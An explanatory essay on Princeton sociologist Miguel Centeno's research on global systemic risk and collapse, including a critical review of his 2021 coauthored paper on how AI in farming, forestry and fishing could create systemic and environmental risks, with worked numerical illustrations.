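# Miguel Centeno on AI as a source of global systemic risk

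## Miguel Centeno and the idea of global systemic risk

Miguel A. Centeno is a sociologist at Princeton University who writes about states, war and globalization. For more than a decade he has also studied global systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads through the connections between the world's systems and impairs the whole. These systems carry food, fuel, money, people and data. According to a Columbia Club lecture notice, *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk*, his thesis is that the architecture of these systems may itself be the biggest risk. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a late and small part of this work. Only one of the recent publications listed on Princeton University's page *Miguel Angel Centeno* has AI in its title. That 2021 paper, written with Victor Galaz and thirteen others, applies a concept he had already developed in work on volcanoes, ports and banks.

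Centeno's curriculum vitae lists a history degree from Yale in 1980, a doctorate in sociology there in 1990, and a post at Princeton from that year. His early books are about power in Latin America. *Democracy within Reason* (1994) covers technocrats in Mexico, and *Blood and Debt* (2002) covers war and the making of nation-states. *Global Capitalism* (2010, with Joseph Cohen) and *War and Society* (2016, with Elaine Enriquez) are broader in scope. Since 1999 he has also directed the International Networks Archive, a project on mapping globalization, so he was studying global networks well before he studied how they might fail. He became vice dean of Princeton's school of public and international affairs in July 2019, as Kelly (2019) reported in *Miguel Centeno Named Vice Dean of Woodrow Wilson School*. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' profile, *Miguel A. Centeno*,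 now lists him as Executive Vice Dean, with two professorships.

### The research community and the 2015 article

In September 2012 Centeno organized a two-day conference on "emergent risk", which led to a standing research group. He and four colleagues, including the economist Avinash Dixit and the philosopher Adam Elga, made the case for the group in the Princeton Institute for International and Regional Studies proposal *Global Systemic Risk* (2013). The institute, where Centeno had been founding director, promised up to $750,000 over three years, according to Princeton University's page on the group. The 22 core scholars included an ecologist, a computer scientist, a probabilist and several historians. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on human extinction, gave the group a talk in 2013. The group limited itself to human-made organizational systems and to dangers that might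 arrive in the short or medium term.

The group's main theoretical statement is *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (Centeno, Nag, Patterson and colleagues, 2015), an article in the *Annual Review of Sociology*. It defines the global system as the "tightly coupled interactions" that keep information, capital, goods, services and people flowing. Tight coupling means links so direct and fast that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. The definition assumes tight coupling, so evidence that world trade, for example, really is tightly coupled has to come from the cases.

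Four general concepts organize the article: globality, complexity, networks and the nature of risk. The group's 2013 proposal helps explain what they meant by each. Globality is the reach of the flows, which began to grow very fast in the 1970s. Complexity covers several properties, which the proposal illustrates with air traffic. The world's flight network on a given day results from millions of separate decisions, with no central office in charge. Effects are also not proportional to causes, so a blown tire in Detroit may lead to canceled flights in Tokyo. Describing a system as a network of nodes and links lets researchers ask which nodes carry so much traffic that others cannot do without them. Under risk, the group wanted to include outcomes to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability, as well as "black swans", events of very low probability and extreme effect.

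The article uses five cases as empirical support for the concept: trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health. The group's other writings show why each is a candidate.

Finance is the clearest example. In the proposal, the group traced the crisis of 2007–2008 to a housing bubble and misbehavior by some financiers, but attributed the global threat to ties among market participants so dense that hardly anyone could estimate the real risk of a transaction. Healthy, well-behaved firms failed along with the rest. The worry in trade is concentration, because a large share of the world's freight goes through six passages (Panama, Suez, Gibraltar, the Bosporus, Hormuz and Malacca), and manufacturers have cut both their inventories and the number of their suppliers. Infrastructure matters because other systems depend on it, and public health because an infected traveler can cross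 the world before any health authority reacts. Climate change differs from the other four because the world economy itself produces the shock. When Centeno later listed exogenous causes of collapse, which come from outside the system, he included a shift in climate only if it was "not self induced". Self-induced climate change belongs with the endogenous causes, which arise inside the system.

### How a small failure becomes a large one

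Most of this rests on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a normal accident, a failure that arises from the ordinary working of a complex, tightly coupled system. Perrow calls these accidents normal because they can happen without an unusually defective part or an especially careless operator, though they need not be frequent. Two small faults combine in a way the designers never considered, and tight coupling spreads the failure before anyone understands it. Both conditions matter. If a complex system has slack, people have time to work out what is going wrong, and if a tightly coupled system is simple, they can foresee the trouble and drill for it. Perrow was writing in 1984 about engineered systems. Others have since applied the idea to finance, and *A Proposal for Integrating Theories of Complexity*, by Haas, Laubichler and colleagues, applies it to global systemic risk in general.

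Centeno's group frames the idea more statistically. As people connect more parts, the possible outcomes multiply, and some bad ones become likely simply because there are so many. Each of *n* parts can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairwise links. Ten parts have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. Adding a part to a system of *n* adds *n* possible links, one to each existing part, so the eleventh part adds 10 and the hundred-and-first adds 100. The number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of pairs. In the slides for a lecture in Warsaw, Princeton University's *Global Systemic Risk* (2022), Centeno points out that 100 agents can form 2<sup>100</sup> different groups, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too many for a full description of the system.

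These are counts of possible links, however, and real networks use a small fraction of them. A Kenyan flower grower deals with only a few buyers and an airline. The formula therefore shows why nobody can check every interaction in advance, but not how likely any of them is to go wrong.

A cascading failure is one in which each broken part overloads or disables the next. Suppose three power lines carry 60 units each and can bear 80. If one trips, its load moves to the other two, which now carry 90 each and also trip, so a single fault blacks out the region. If the engineers had built the lines to bear 100, the other two would have held. Whether the failure spreads here depends on spare capacity, which is what cost-cutters look to remove.

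In the Warsaw slides, Centeno distinguishes two kinds of risk in such systems. Systemic risk is the risk that a system's interconnections pose to the system itself, and its study concerns cascades and thresholds, or how a local risk becomes a global one. Emergent risk also comes from how the parts fit together, but examining each part separately would not reveal it. A bank whose failure brings down its creditors is an example of systemic risk. An example of emergent risk might be a market in which every bank follows a sensible rule, such as selling when prices drop, and their combined sales cause a crash. The distinction is not very firm, and the group has changed it. In 2013 its members used "emergent risk" for the threat that the system poses to its own parts, such as the sound firms that failed in 2008, and "systemic risk" for the threat that a failing part poses to the system. The older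 version is arguably easier to apply, since it depends only on the direction of the harm.

### Efficiency and its price

Centeno's favorite example is the Icelandic eruption of April 2010. Ash can damage aircraft engines, so flights across much of Europe stopped for about a week. According to Princeton University's *A Risky Proposition*, workers on Kenyan flower farms lost their jobs because the crop could not reach Europe, and Nissan halted production of some models in Japan because it lacked parts. The shock came from outside the economic system, but it reached these countries, both far from the ash, through man-made supply chains that depended on prompt delivery. Cut flowers spoil quickly, and a factory that receives parts only as it needs them has no reserve when deliveries stop.

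The ash cloud shows clearly how far a disruption can reach, but it did not become a systemic failure. It is weaker evidence that the whole system is in danger, because the damage mostly did not spread beyond the places it first hit. The idle car plant did not disable anything of comparable size, and the flows resumed once planes were flying again.

Food in Puerto Rico shows the trade-off more clearly. In a 2016 Princeton Alumni Weekly interview, *We're in This Together*, Centeno said that the island usually has about two weeks' worth of food, and that importing much of what it eats is efficient until something such as bad weather closes a port. Assume for simplicity that people live entirely off the stock while the port is shut. A 10-day closure would leave four days of food, and most people would hardly notice. A 20-day closure would use up the stock on day 14 and leave people with no food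 for six days. (If officials knew the length in advance and rationed from the start, everyone would get 70 percent of normal.) Doubling the length of the closure creates an emergency because serious harm begins only when the stock runs out. Getting through any number of 10-day closures would therefore not show how the island would fare in a 20-day one.

To cover the longer closure, importers would have to hold six more days of food, about 43 percent more than they do now, every day, for an event that may not come for decades. A wholesaler has good reason to refuse, because carrying the extra stock would raise its prices and drive customers to competitors. This explains Centeno's remark to the Princeton Alumni Weekly that "you are paying for that efficiency." The savings appear every quarter, but the harm is invisible until a disruption occurs. His group had made the point more carefully in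 2013, when it granted that lean inventories, outsourcing and economies of scale are each economically optimal and objected only that, past a certain point, they endanger the system. They do so by reducing its resilience, which is its capacity to absorb a shock and keep performing its function.

Not all of his examples are linear. In the same interview he described how industrial fleets thinned the fish stocks off the Horn of Africa to feed people thousands of miles away, and how local fishermen, with nothing left to catch, turned to piracy and threatened deliveries of food aid. This account leaves out much of the history of Somali piracy, but it illustrates a loop in which one part of the food system damages another through people whom nobody in either part had taken into account.

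Asked for his biggest concern, Centeno named the internet. He told Princeton University that its design makes it fairly robust, but he worries about how much now depends on it, including electrical grids, banks and transport. He said that going back to the technology of 1975 would mean dismantling ships and planes and making them work without the internet. The system might also fail without sabotage. The argument is about the internet's position in a network. If ten systems each have a backup, and all ten backups need the internet, an internet failure would disable all ten. Centeno offers a judgment, but no estimate, of how likely a failure on that scale is.

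### Why the usual remedies fall short

Centeno reviewed four standard responses for Princeton University and found a problem with each. Warning systems, such as better measures of financial risk, help only up to a point. *Finance & Development* (2017), the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes an example. In April 2007 the IMF signaled concern about growing risks but concluded, citing stress tests conducted by investment banks, that the weakness was confined to parts of the subprime mortgage market and was unlikely to pose a serious systemic risk. Even an accurate warning helps only if people believe it, and Elga suspected that people mostly do not until a disaster has hit them. He was running experiments to test his hypothesis that many people misjudge small risks of catastrophic failure.

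Rules can cause unintended problems, and Centeno's example was environmental regulation meant to slow global warming. Vu Chau, an undergraduate fellow of the community, added a point about banking that seems more fundamental. A banking system can fail even when its members behave prudently and follow the regulations, though regulators before the crisis had assumed that the system was safe if every bank was safe. Safety nets, such as redundant equipment on a power grid, are expensive and may encourage the people they protect to take more risk. Shut-off switches, such as quarantine, are hard to operate and raise ethical difficulties. Closing a border to stop a disease, for example, also keeps out nurses and medicines.

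His own answer was that "maybe we need a better system as a whole", since nobody can any longer repair finance or food separately. This diagnosis follows from the rest of his argument, but the advice is thin. He does not really show that the four remedies fail, only that each has a drawback. Extra stock in Puerto Rico, for example, is a safety net, and by the arithmetic above it would work. In *A Delusion of Control* (2024), Centeno and three coauthors call the belief that individuals or societies can fully control such systems a dangerous optimism bias. They also reject resignation, and ask for better study of the systems and for forms of governance that start from interdependence. They do not propose withdrawing from the world economy. The group wrote in 2013 that few would argue for self-sufficiency even if it were possible, and that global transactions had indisputably improved many lives.

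### Do connections not also help?

That concession leads to the main difficulty with the concept, which is that connections carry help as well as harm. They let a country with a failed harvest buy grain from one with a good harvest, and they spread a loss among many people so that it ruins nobody. Some years before COVID-19, Centeno told Princeton University that the conditions existed for a pandemic which "we would not be able to resolve", and he was right about the conditions. But the networks that spread the virus also carried its genetic sequence to laboratories around the world within weeks, and vaccines followed in less than a year. Since connections can reduce risk as well as increase it, showing that the world is highly connected does not establish that the risk is high.

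In the power line example, sharing load prevents small outages but makes a total one possible. Suppose there are ten lines, each carrying 60 units and able to bear 80. If they share their load, losing one line raises the load on each of the others to about 67 units, and losing two raises it to 75, so no customer loses power. With separate lines, the same losses would cut off a tenth or a fifth of customers, so the objection is right up to this point. But if a third line is lost, the remaining seven must each carry almost 86 units and all of them fail, whereas separate lines would still serve seven in ten customers.

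This suggests that the objector and Centeno are describing the same network under shocks of different sizes. One would expect a system like this to absorb shocks right up to the third failure, so a long record of absorbed shocks cannot settle the dispute. Renn, Lucas and colleagues reach a similar view in *Things are different today* (2017), a separate account of systemic risk that draws on the financial crisis and on physics. They argue that global systems go through calm periods, when a few large-scale quantities such as interest rates describe them well enough, and then through critical moments, when the whole system becomes unstable and a chance event among the small actors can send it toward very different futures. On this account, the benefits of connection are real but visible mostly in the calm periods.

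Renn and colleagues take seriously the complaint that nobody can measure systemic risk. They quote the economist John Taylor, who wrote in 2009 that systemic risk had no clear operational definition or measure, and they criticize the definitions in circulation. One popular definition is the breakdown of an entire system, with correlated failures among its parts. They observe that this would also cover the death of an animal or the lighting of a match. Centeno's phrase in the Warsaw slides, risk to the "system" from its interconnections, is open to much the same criticism on its own, although the slides go on to give a stricter definition that ties systemic risk to lasting collapse.

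Their remedy is to give up the search for one standard definition and reason from agreed examples, such as the crisis of 2007–2008 and climate change. They conclude from these that systemic risks are global, densely interconnected, non-linear (often with unknown tipping points) and stochastic, meaning that more than one future is possible. This is probably the best reply available to Centeno, because it lets him sort cases without a measure of systemic risk. His own examples differ in how many of the four properties they have. The financial crisis has all of them. The ash cloud was global and densely interconnected but hardly non-linear or stochastic, since the losses grew roughly with the number of days flights were grounded and ended soon after flights resumed. Puerto Rico's food supply has a threshold but is local.

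An analyst can go beyond sorting and measure how tight the coupling is at a single link by comparing the days of stock on the island with the days a port is likely to stay shut. Measuring the global system would require such figures for a vast number of links, and many of those figures are trade secrets. It would also require some account of how the links interact. In their 2013 proposal, Centeno and his colleagues asked whether systemic risk rises in step with complexity or jumps at thresholds. Nine years later, the Warsaw slides included a count of possible links but still no measure of the system as a whole.

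## The 2021 paper on AI and systemic risks to sustainability

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021) is Centeno's one substantial publication on AI. It came out of two workshops in 2019, at Princeton in January and in New York in October. Victor Galaz, a political scientist at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, is the lead and corresponding author, and Centeno is listed second of fifteen authors. According to the paper's author statement, Centeno helped conceive the study and draft the text but did not collect or analyze the data. The statement doesn't identify which sentences are his, so the paper's claims can only be attributed to the group as a whole.

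The authors use "AI" to mean machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They also cover "associated technologies" that contain it, such as a tractor that steers by camera. They define systemic risks as those that "evolve from networked interactions in complex systems", citing Centeno's 2015 article. A discussion draft by the same fifteen people, *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), has a stricter definition, in which disruptions could also spread through the system by contagion.

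The authors study early uses of AI in farming, forestry and fishing, with some attention to cities. They leave out how AI might help slow climate change, as well as AI's own energy use and carbon footprint, direct effects that they say others had already covered. They were writing before chatbots became common, and a typical system in their examples is a program that advises a farmer on how much fertilizer to spread.

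### The data on companies and on ethics principles

The published article maps 1,114 companies that develop sensors, robots or AI-supported analysis for these sectors, using data from Crunchbase, a database of companies and investors. Farming is by far the most prominent sector, and China and the United States have the largest investments. The article's text gives no worldwide total. Coauthor Seth Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whose *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability* puts worldwide investment at $8.5 billion over 2007–2020. It also reports that the United States has the most companies, but that China has invested almost 3.5 times as much. If both figures are right, the American share cannot have been much more than $1.9 billion.

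The draft included only 339 companies. According to its appendix, between July 2018 and February 2020 the team ran about 2,000 web searches in English and read industry reports to catch firms those searches would miss. They found 424 names, then dropped 48 organizations of the wrong type, such as universities, and 37 companies they could not reach by email. Excluding companies for that second reason makes sense for a survey, which the team was also planning, but not for a map. Of the companies that remained, 275 were in farming, 53 in aquaculture and marine extraction, and 11 in forestry. Funding data existed for 177 of the 339, or 52 percent. The increase from 339 to 1,114 companies probably reflects the change of method rather than growth in the industry.

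Only 32 companies replied to the survey, and nine of those declined to take part. The team looked at company websites instead and found that only 46 of the 339 companies, or 14 percent, had a public data policy, nearly always an ordinary privacy policy.

These numbers show that money is flowing into the field. They are of little use for judging systemic risk, because a list of companies does not include how many farms use each product or whether the products depend on the same few suppliers. Taken at face value, the count of 1,114 separate developers might even be reassuring.

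For the second dataset, the team searched 186 documents on AI ethics and governance for keywords. They began with 255 entries in a database kept by Nesta, a British foundation, removed 73 that were unavailable or irrelevant, and added four that they thought important, including Google's principles. Words such as "transparency", "accountability" and "bias" appeared far more often than words about climate, biodiversity, farms or oceans. Galaz and colleagues call this a "rough and imperfect metric", which is fair, since a requirement that all AI systems be accountable covers one that manages a forest, whether or not the word "forest" appears. The count is decent evidence of what the drafters were thinking about, but weaker evidence of a gap in what the principles require.

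### Four ways in which AI could do harm

Algorithmic bias can enter at three points. First, if the training data are poor, a model may give small farmers incorrect advice and reduce their yield. Second, if a company sells a small farm a model built for a large industrial one, the advice may fail. Galaz and colleagues call this transfer context bias. In the draft, they mention forest and carbon models developed in Australia that led to controversy when they were transferred to Indonesia. A changing climate can have much the same effect on a model that stays in place, since the old records no longer describe the land. Third, a user may misread a system that works as designed. Galaz and colleagues report that many farmers have used precision tools to put more rather than less nitrogen fertilizer on the poor parts of a field, in the hope of a better harvest.

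Bias leads to allocative harm, which occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. Poor people tend to be the least represented in digital data, so they are likely to get the worst advice.

Cost, as well as data, makes access unequal. If a system cost $10,000 a year regardless of the size of the farm, that would be $100 an acre on a 100-acre farm and $1 an acre on a 10,000-acre farm. Large farms also save more on labor. But the authors think giving everyone the technology would not remove the problem, because the firms that sell seed and machinery are turning into data companies. A firm that knows a farmer's yields and debts could charge him more or tie him to a bad contract. Automation could also take work from migrant laborers, and the authors have the same worry about small-scale fisheries and forestry businesses, which employ an estimated 37 million and 41 million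 people respectively.

The third risk is closest to Centeno's earlier work. AI adds nodes and links to systems that were already complex, so the authors expect normal accidents in places such as a regional food supply chain. An outside attacker can exploit the same links. Digital farms need a constant flow of data between sensors, remote computers and machines, which an attacker can interrupt at any stage. Neither of the two incidents that the authors describe quite fits this risk. Ransomware closed numerous American meat plants in June 2021, which shows that food processing depends on computers but not that AI made it more fragile. The other incident, the 2019 indictment of a former Monsanto employee who had been caught at an airport with the company's fertilizer software, was a case of espionage that caused no cascading failure.

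The last risk, the trade-off between efficiency and resilience, has more to do with ecology than computers. A manager who wants to maximize the yield of one crop has no reason to keep the other plants and animals on the land. Some of these pollinate crops, eat pests or break down dead matter, and where several species do the same job, one can replace another that dies out. Removing them may do no harm in an ordinary year. But when a drought or an unfamiliar pest arrives, fewer species can cope with it, and the ecosystem may shift abruptly into a poorer state. Some of these shifts show hysteresis, meaning that removing the cause does not restore the earlier state.

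If AI-driven automation pays best on large farms, investors will favor large, uniform fields, although Galaz and colleagues cite evidence that smaller farms tend to be more productive and more biodiverse over longer periods. Farmers may also lose local knowledge that was built up over generations and that sensors don't record. The researchers acknowledge that such effects would be hard to test, since many things other than technology change how people use land. The effects also depend on the goals the system's owner sets, because a system told to protect soil and pollinators as well as yield would make different recommendations from one told only to maximize yield.

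The draft listed a fifth risk, misinformation about climate and the environment spread by automated accounts. Its examples included conspiracy theories during the Australian bushfires of 2019, but the authors warned that the studies behind these examples had not passed peer review. The published article does not include this risk.

### One model on a hundred farms

The authors worry about biased models and about failures that spread, but they do not work out what happens when many farms rely on the same model. Suppose a hundred farms take planting advice from AI, and each has a 1 percent chance of getting ruinous advice in any season. On average, one farm per season would get ruinous advice, whether each farm has its own model or all of them share one.

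If the farms share a model, all hundred fail together in one season out of a hundred. If they use a hundred models that err independently, the chance that every farm fails in the same season is 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>, which is effectively zero, and five or more farms fail together in only about one season in 300.

The shared model will still look safer most of the time. With separate models, at least one farm fails in 63 percent of seasons, so people hear about failures regularly. With the shared model, there is a 90 percent chance of ten seasons in a row without a failure.

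Whether the shared model is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If a hundred failures at once are a hundred times as bad as one, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. But if the region can replace the harvest of up to 20 farms and goes hungry beyond that, separate models will practically never cause hunger, while the shared one will do so about once a century. A shared model could also be more accurate, because it learns from every farm. If its error rate fell to 0.2 percent, a sensible person might accept it, because the expected number of failures would fall by four-fifths, even though a one-in-500 chance of losing everything would remain.

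Full independence is unrealistic because competing companies may train on the same satellite images or build on the same underlying software. If half of each farm's risk came from a common source like these, the chance of total failure would be about 0.5 percent, far closer to the chance with one shared model than with independent models. The risk of total failure therefore can't be determined from the count of 1,114 companies alone.

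### What the existing rules miss

The example also helps explain why Galaz and colleagues criticize proposed AI rules for dealing mostly with individual risks, such as a product's safety for its buyer. An inspector who tests the model on one farm will find a failure rate of 1 percent, whether one farm uses the model or a hundred do.

They find similar gaps in standards and regulation. Technical standards for trustworthy AI concentrate on how an organization handles known social problems such as bias, while standards for farm machinery and environmental management rarely consider AI's wider effects. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, then only a proposal, mentioned environmental sustainability as something developers might take on voluntarily. Ethics principles could help with some of the risks. For instance, requiring a forestry system to be explainable and to adapt to a changing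 climate would reduce transfer context bias. But developers do not usually pay for environmental damage, so they have little reason to follow a principle that costs them money. Environmental law cannot be relied on to fill the gap either, since governments have failed to stop the loss of ecosystems even without AI.

The paper proposes governance that is "hybrid and highly adaptive". It would combine mandatory rules with self-regulation, involve companies as well as governments, and change as the climate, ecosystems and technology change. The proposal is reasonable but leaves out most of the detail. It does not name a body that would watch for shared faults, or specify what findings should cause a rule to tighten. A regulator who took the hundred farms seriously would first want to know how many farms depend on each model, and the paper does not propose a way to collect that figure.

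### Are these risks systemic?

Galaz and colleagues call many of their risks "tentative" and hard to quantify precisely. They define risk as the possibility of harm, commonly measured by multiplying its probability by its severity, but they estimate neither for any of the risks they discuss. They also concede that it is hard to tell whether the dangers are specific to AI or come from using any new technology before institutions have adapted to it. Each of the article's four discussions ends with a list of research questions, and the article is best read as a research agenda. Scopus, a citation database, lists 376 citations of it.

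A more basic problem is that the first two risks may not be systemic. If systemic risks arise from networked interactions, bad advice to one farmer is not a systemic risk, and neither is a price that only large farms can afford. Both are unfair and could be widespread, but a harm can affect many farms without spreading from one to another. Researchers do use the term more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of the academic literature, includes structural discrimination alongside environmental harm and loss of control. But this broader use doesn't show that bias fits the definition Galaz, Centeno and their colleagues chose.

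A better defense is that the two risks contribute to the others. Unequal access could push small farms out of business, leaving larger, more uniform and less resilient landscapes. Bias endangers a whole region when many farms use the same biased model. Even then, the hundred farms fail from a common cause and no farm brings down its neighbor, so this is still not contagion by the draft's stricter definition. It becomes a cascading failure only if the lost harvest disables something else, such as the mills and shippers that depend on it.

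### Later evidence

Galaz later wrote a chapter with Samuel Segun and Maria Schewenius, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms*, which cites work from 2025. It repeats the three forms of bias in nearly the same words, so it does not count as independent confirmation. It also maps where research takes place. Across more than 8,500 studies on AI and sustainability, the study sites and the researchers are mostly in large economies such as the United States, China and India, and in Western Europe. Niger, whose population may double by 2054, does not appear at all. Of two countries acutely exposed to rising seas, Tuvalu does not appear and the Maldives appear twice. This supports the 2021 claim that data are scarcest where people are most vulnerable, but it does not show that anyone in those places has received bad advice.

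There is more direct evidence on whether models transfer between settings, but it comes from waste sorting rather than farming. For *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed two specialists in waste-sorting robots. One had trained a model at one plant and found that it did not work at another plant nearby. The other's company had tried to build a universal model for all kinds of waste and gave up, partly because of the cost. If waste varies this much between nearby plants, differences in soil and weather probably cause similar problems for models used on farms. However, Schön and colleagues describe the 2021 claim about farms as a hypothesis, and the food systems specialist they quote says only that small farmers growing indigenous crops "might be overlooked". They present their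 six interviews as illustrations, not as empirical evidence.

The example of the waste plants also complicates the worry about shared models. If a company finds that its model fails at the next site and builds a new one for each site, the plants are less likely to fail at the same time. Transfer context bias and a shared point of failure are both serious when a company sells the same model everywhere, whether or not it suits the site. When buyers notice the bias and insist on local models, they also remove some of the risk of a shared failure.

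The same interviews give some support to the warning about efficiency. One of the waste specialists said his company tunes its robots for either speed or the share of recyclable material recovered, depending on what the customer wants. The other said that speed without accuracy yields a worse product and less environmental benefit. The trade-off therefore exists in practice, but the customer decides how to make it. Neither remark is evidence about whether AI makes ecosystems more brittle, which remains the least tested part of the argument.

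The later work offers even less evidence on cascades. Schön and colleagues warn that reliance on a few models and platforms could make unconnected sectors fail together, but they base this on earlier literature, including the 2021 paper, so their warning adds no new support for the hypothesis.

Of the choices made in the 2021 paper, leaving out AI's energy use has held up worst. The Stockholm chapter now begins with energy, water and electronic waste. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey forecast that data centers' demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. One of their interviewees, who studies oil and gas, had seen the first data centers seeking a direct gas connection, while gas companies use AI in everything from exploration to leak detection. Each industry would then depend on the other. The 2021 definition covers this kind of networked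 interaction, but the paper excluded energy use as a direct effect.

### What Centeno himself has said about AI

Apart from this paper, Centeno appears to have published no article, lecture or interview that sets out his own view of AI. His most closely related remarks are about dependence on the internet, and they concern networks in general.

Centeno's research group has stayed interested in the subject, mainly through Galaz. In February 2025 it cosponsored a talk by Galaz at Princeton University on *Dark Machines*, his book about AI and the living planet. Centeno is due to speak on December 10, 2026, with John Ikenberry and Zia Mian, on a panel about global disorder and risk. The announcement in Princeton University's *Global Existential Challenges Seminar Series* does not mention AI. There is no record of how likely Centeno thinks AI is to cause a systemic failure, or of whether he would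 still endorse every part of the 2021 paper.

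## Systemic collapse and its lessons for technology

In 2023 Centeno and three colleagues from the research group, Peter Callahan, Paul Larcey and Thayer Patterson, published *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of twenty chapters on how societies fail and what this might mean for the present one. The book came out of a Princeton network on historical collapse, led by Centeno, that included sociologists, historians and physicists. Its members hoped to find out whether all failed societies are alike or each fails in its own way. In *SPIA Researchers Co-Edit Book With Contributions From Global Scholars*, Drumm quotes Centeno as saying that he had always been fascinated by post-apocalyptic movies and wanted to look at the subject systematically.

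Eight chapters are historical, ranging from the end of the Bronze Age kingdoms around 1177 BCE to the blockade of Leningrad. Others deal with theory, climate, forecasting and bee colonies. The editors also included societies that survived a crisis, such as the Byzantine Empire after 650.

### What counts as a collapse

In the Warsaw slides from Princeton University, Centeno sets three conditions for a systemic collapse. An event must critically impair the system's ability to perform its core function. The damage must show hysteresis, meaning that it outlasts its cause. The main cause must lie within the system, although an outside shock may trigger the collapse.

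In *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021), which became a chapter of the book, Hagstrom and Levin explain hysteresis with a ball resting in one of two valleys. If the landscape slowly changes until the ball's valley disappears, the ball rolls into the other one and stays there even if the landscape returns to its old shape.

Their formula also shows how hard the change is to undo. With simple constants, the ground's height at position *m* is *m*<sup>4</sup>/4 − *m*<sup>2</sup>/2 − *hm*, where *h* is the outside pressure. With no pressure, the valleys lie at −1 and 1. A ball in the left valley stays on that side until *h* reaches about 0.385, when the valley disappears and the ball rolls to about 1.15. Reducing the pressure to zero brings the ball back only to 1. Returning it to the left side requires equally strong pressure in the opposite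 direction.

The 2010 ash cloud fails this test. It arguably impaired the core function of European air travel, but flights resumed once the ash cleared, and the main cause was a volcanic eruption.

A conquest can destroy a state for good, but Centeno lists conquest among the exogenous causes, so it does not count either. This distinction can be hard to apply. The Aztec Empire, which has a chapter in the book, fell in 1521 to Spanish soldiers and smallpox, both from outside, but most of the army that took the capital were local peoples, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The classification also depends on how large a system one considers. An invasion comes from outside the defeated state, but it is endogenous to any system that contains both sides. If the system is the whole world, hardly anything is exogenous except events such as volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. The third condition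 therefore excludes much less at the global scale than it does for a single kingdom.

Rome easily meets the second condition, since nobody reunited the western empire for long. Historians still argue about the third, with some giving more weight to civil wars and others to invasions. The first condition is harder to apply because it refers to "an event", and the historian John Haldon told Drumm that the collapse took 250 years, or seven to eight generations. Centeno does not seem to insist on a single event. He told Drumm that collapse need not mean everything falling at once, and that holes appear between the parts of a society while other links remain. But such a slow decline also makes it hard to identify the core function, because an empire may lose the power to tax a province while the farmers there eat much as before.

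### Structure, shocks and legitimacy

In their chapter *Globalization and Fragility*, Centeno, Callahan and colleagues treat a complex society as a system made of other systems, such as farming, water, finance and transport. They write that each of these adds a layer of complexity and fragility. But such systems can also reduce fragility, as irrigation does when it protects farmers from drought, even though its canals can fail. The chapter also covers what helps a society withstand shocks.

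A line quoted in the Warsaw slides also emphasizes structure, suggesting that the trigger of a collapse may be less interesting than "the structure that allows perturbation to amplify through the system". A drought that ruins one kingdom may only inconvenience its neighbor, and the drought cannot explain that difference. The line is less convincing for very large shocks, which would ruin both kingdoms.

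Centeno names four conditions that recur before collapses: divided elites, high inequality, doubts about legitimacy and overuse of the environment. He gives legitimacy special weight because material conditions do not explain it. He told Drumm that a society can survive a lot, and that its chances are much higher "if people do not question basic mutual understandings."

Suppose, for example, that a state has 1,000 taxpayers and enough staff to punish 100 evaders a year, and that people pay only if an evader's chance of punishment is at least 50 percent. In a bad harvest, 150 people cannot pay. An evader still has a 67 percent chance of punishment, so everyone else keeps paying, and the 150 resume when the harvest recovers. In a worse harvest, 250 cannot pay. The chance of punishment falls to 40 percent, and the next year nobody pays. With 1,000 evaders, the chance of punishment is only 10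 percent, so people do not start paying again when harvests improve. To get them to pay, the state would need enough staff to punish 500 people a year, but it has no revenue to hire them.

Suppose instead that 850 of the 1,000 think the tax is rightful and pay whenever they can. After the worse harvest, at most 150 people are tempted to evade, their chance of punishment is 67 percent, and the state recovers without hiring anyone. The harvest and the staff are the same in both cases, so it is legitimacy that removes the hysteresis. This is a good reason to take Centeno's view seriously, though the example doesn't show how often real states have fallen this way.

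### The chapters closest to technology

In the Warsaw slides, Centeno says that complex systems can look stable while they become more fragile. *Conservation of fragility and the collapse of social orders* (Anderies and Levin, 2023) offers an explanation. Societies, like organisms, depend on regulatory feedbacks, which detect disturbances and correct them. These feedbacks link natural resources and the built environment to political and economic decisions, and the resulting network can become so opaque that it hides the system's weak points. For example, when ice builds up on a plane's wing, the autopilot compensates to keep the plane level, so the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct and disconnects. Pilots flying by hand would have a harder flight but would feel the problem sooner.

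Anderies and Levin argue that robustness has hard limits, and that regulation which protects a system against some disturbances leaves it fragile to others. If they are right, engineers can choose where a system is fragile but cannot remove all of its fragility.

Hidden fragility might be detectable from outside. As the valley in Hagstrom and Levin's landscape becomes shallower, the force that returns the ball to the bottom weakens, so the ball takes longer to settle after each small knock. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they have proposed it and growing variance as warning signs for ecosystems and economies.

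The formula above suggests that most of the warning comes late. When the pressure is halfway to the tipping point, the ball takes about 1.5 times as long to settle as it did at the start. At 93 percent of the way it takes about four times as long, and at 99.8 percent about 25 times as long. An observer with noisy data could easily miss the early slowing.

Hagstrom and Levin concede that warning signs of this kind have worked less well than hoped. Real systems are more complicated than a ball in a valley, and false alarms are common, partly because researchers set their thresholds using systems they already knew would tip. Some transitions also have no precursor. If a hard enough knock throws the ball over the ridge while its valley is still deep, there is no slowing down to observe. Hagstrom and Levin think warnings are possible where the valley disappears, which physicists call a spinodal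 instability. So the method might detect the slow weakening of a power grid, but it would probably not help with a sudden attack on a healthy one.

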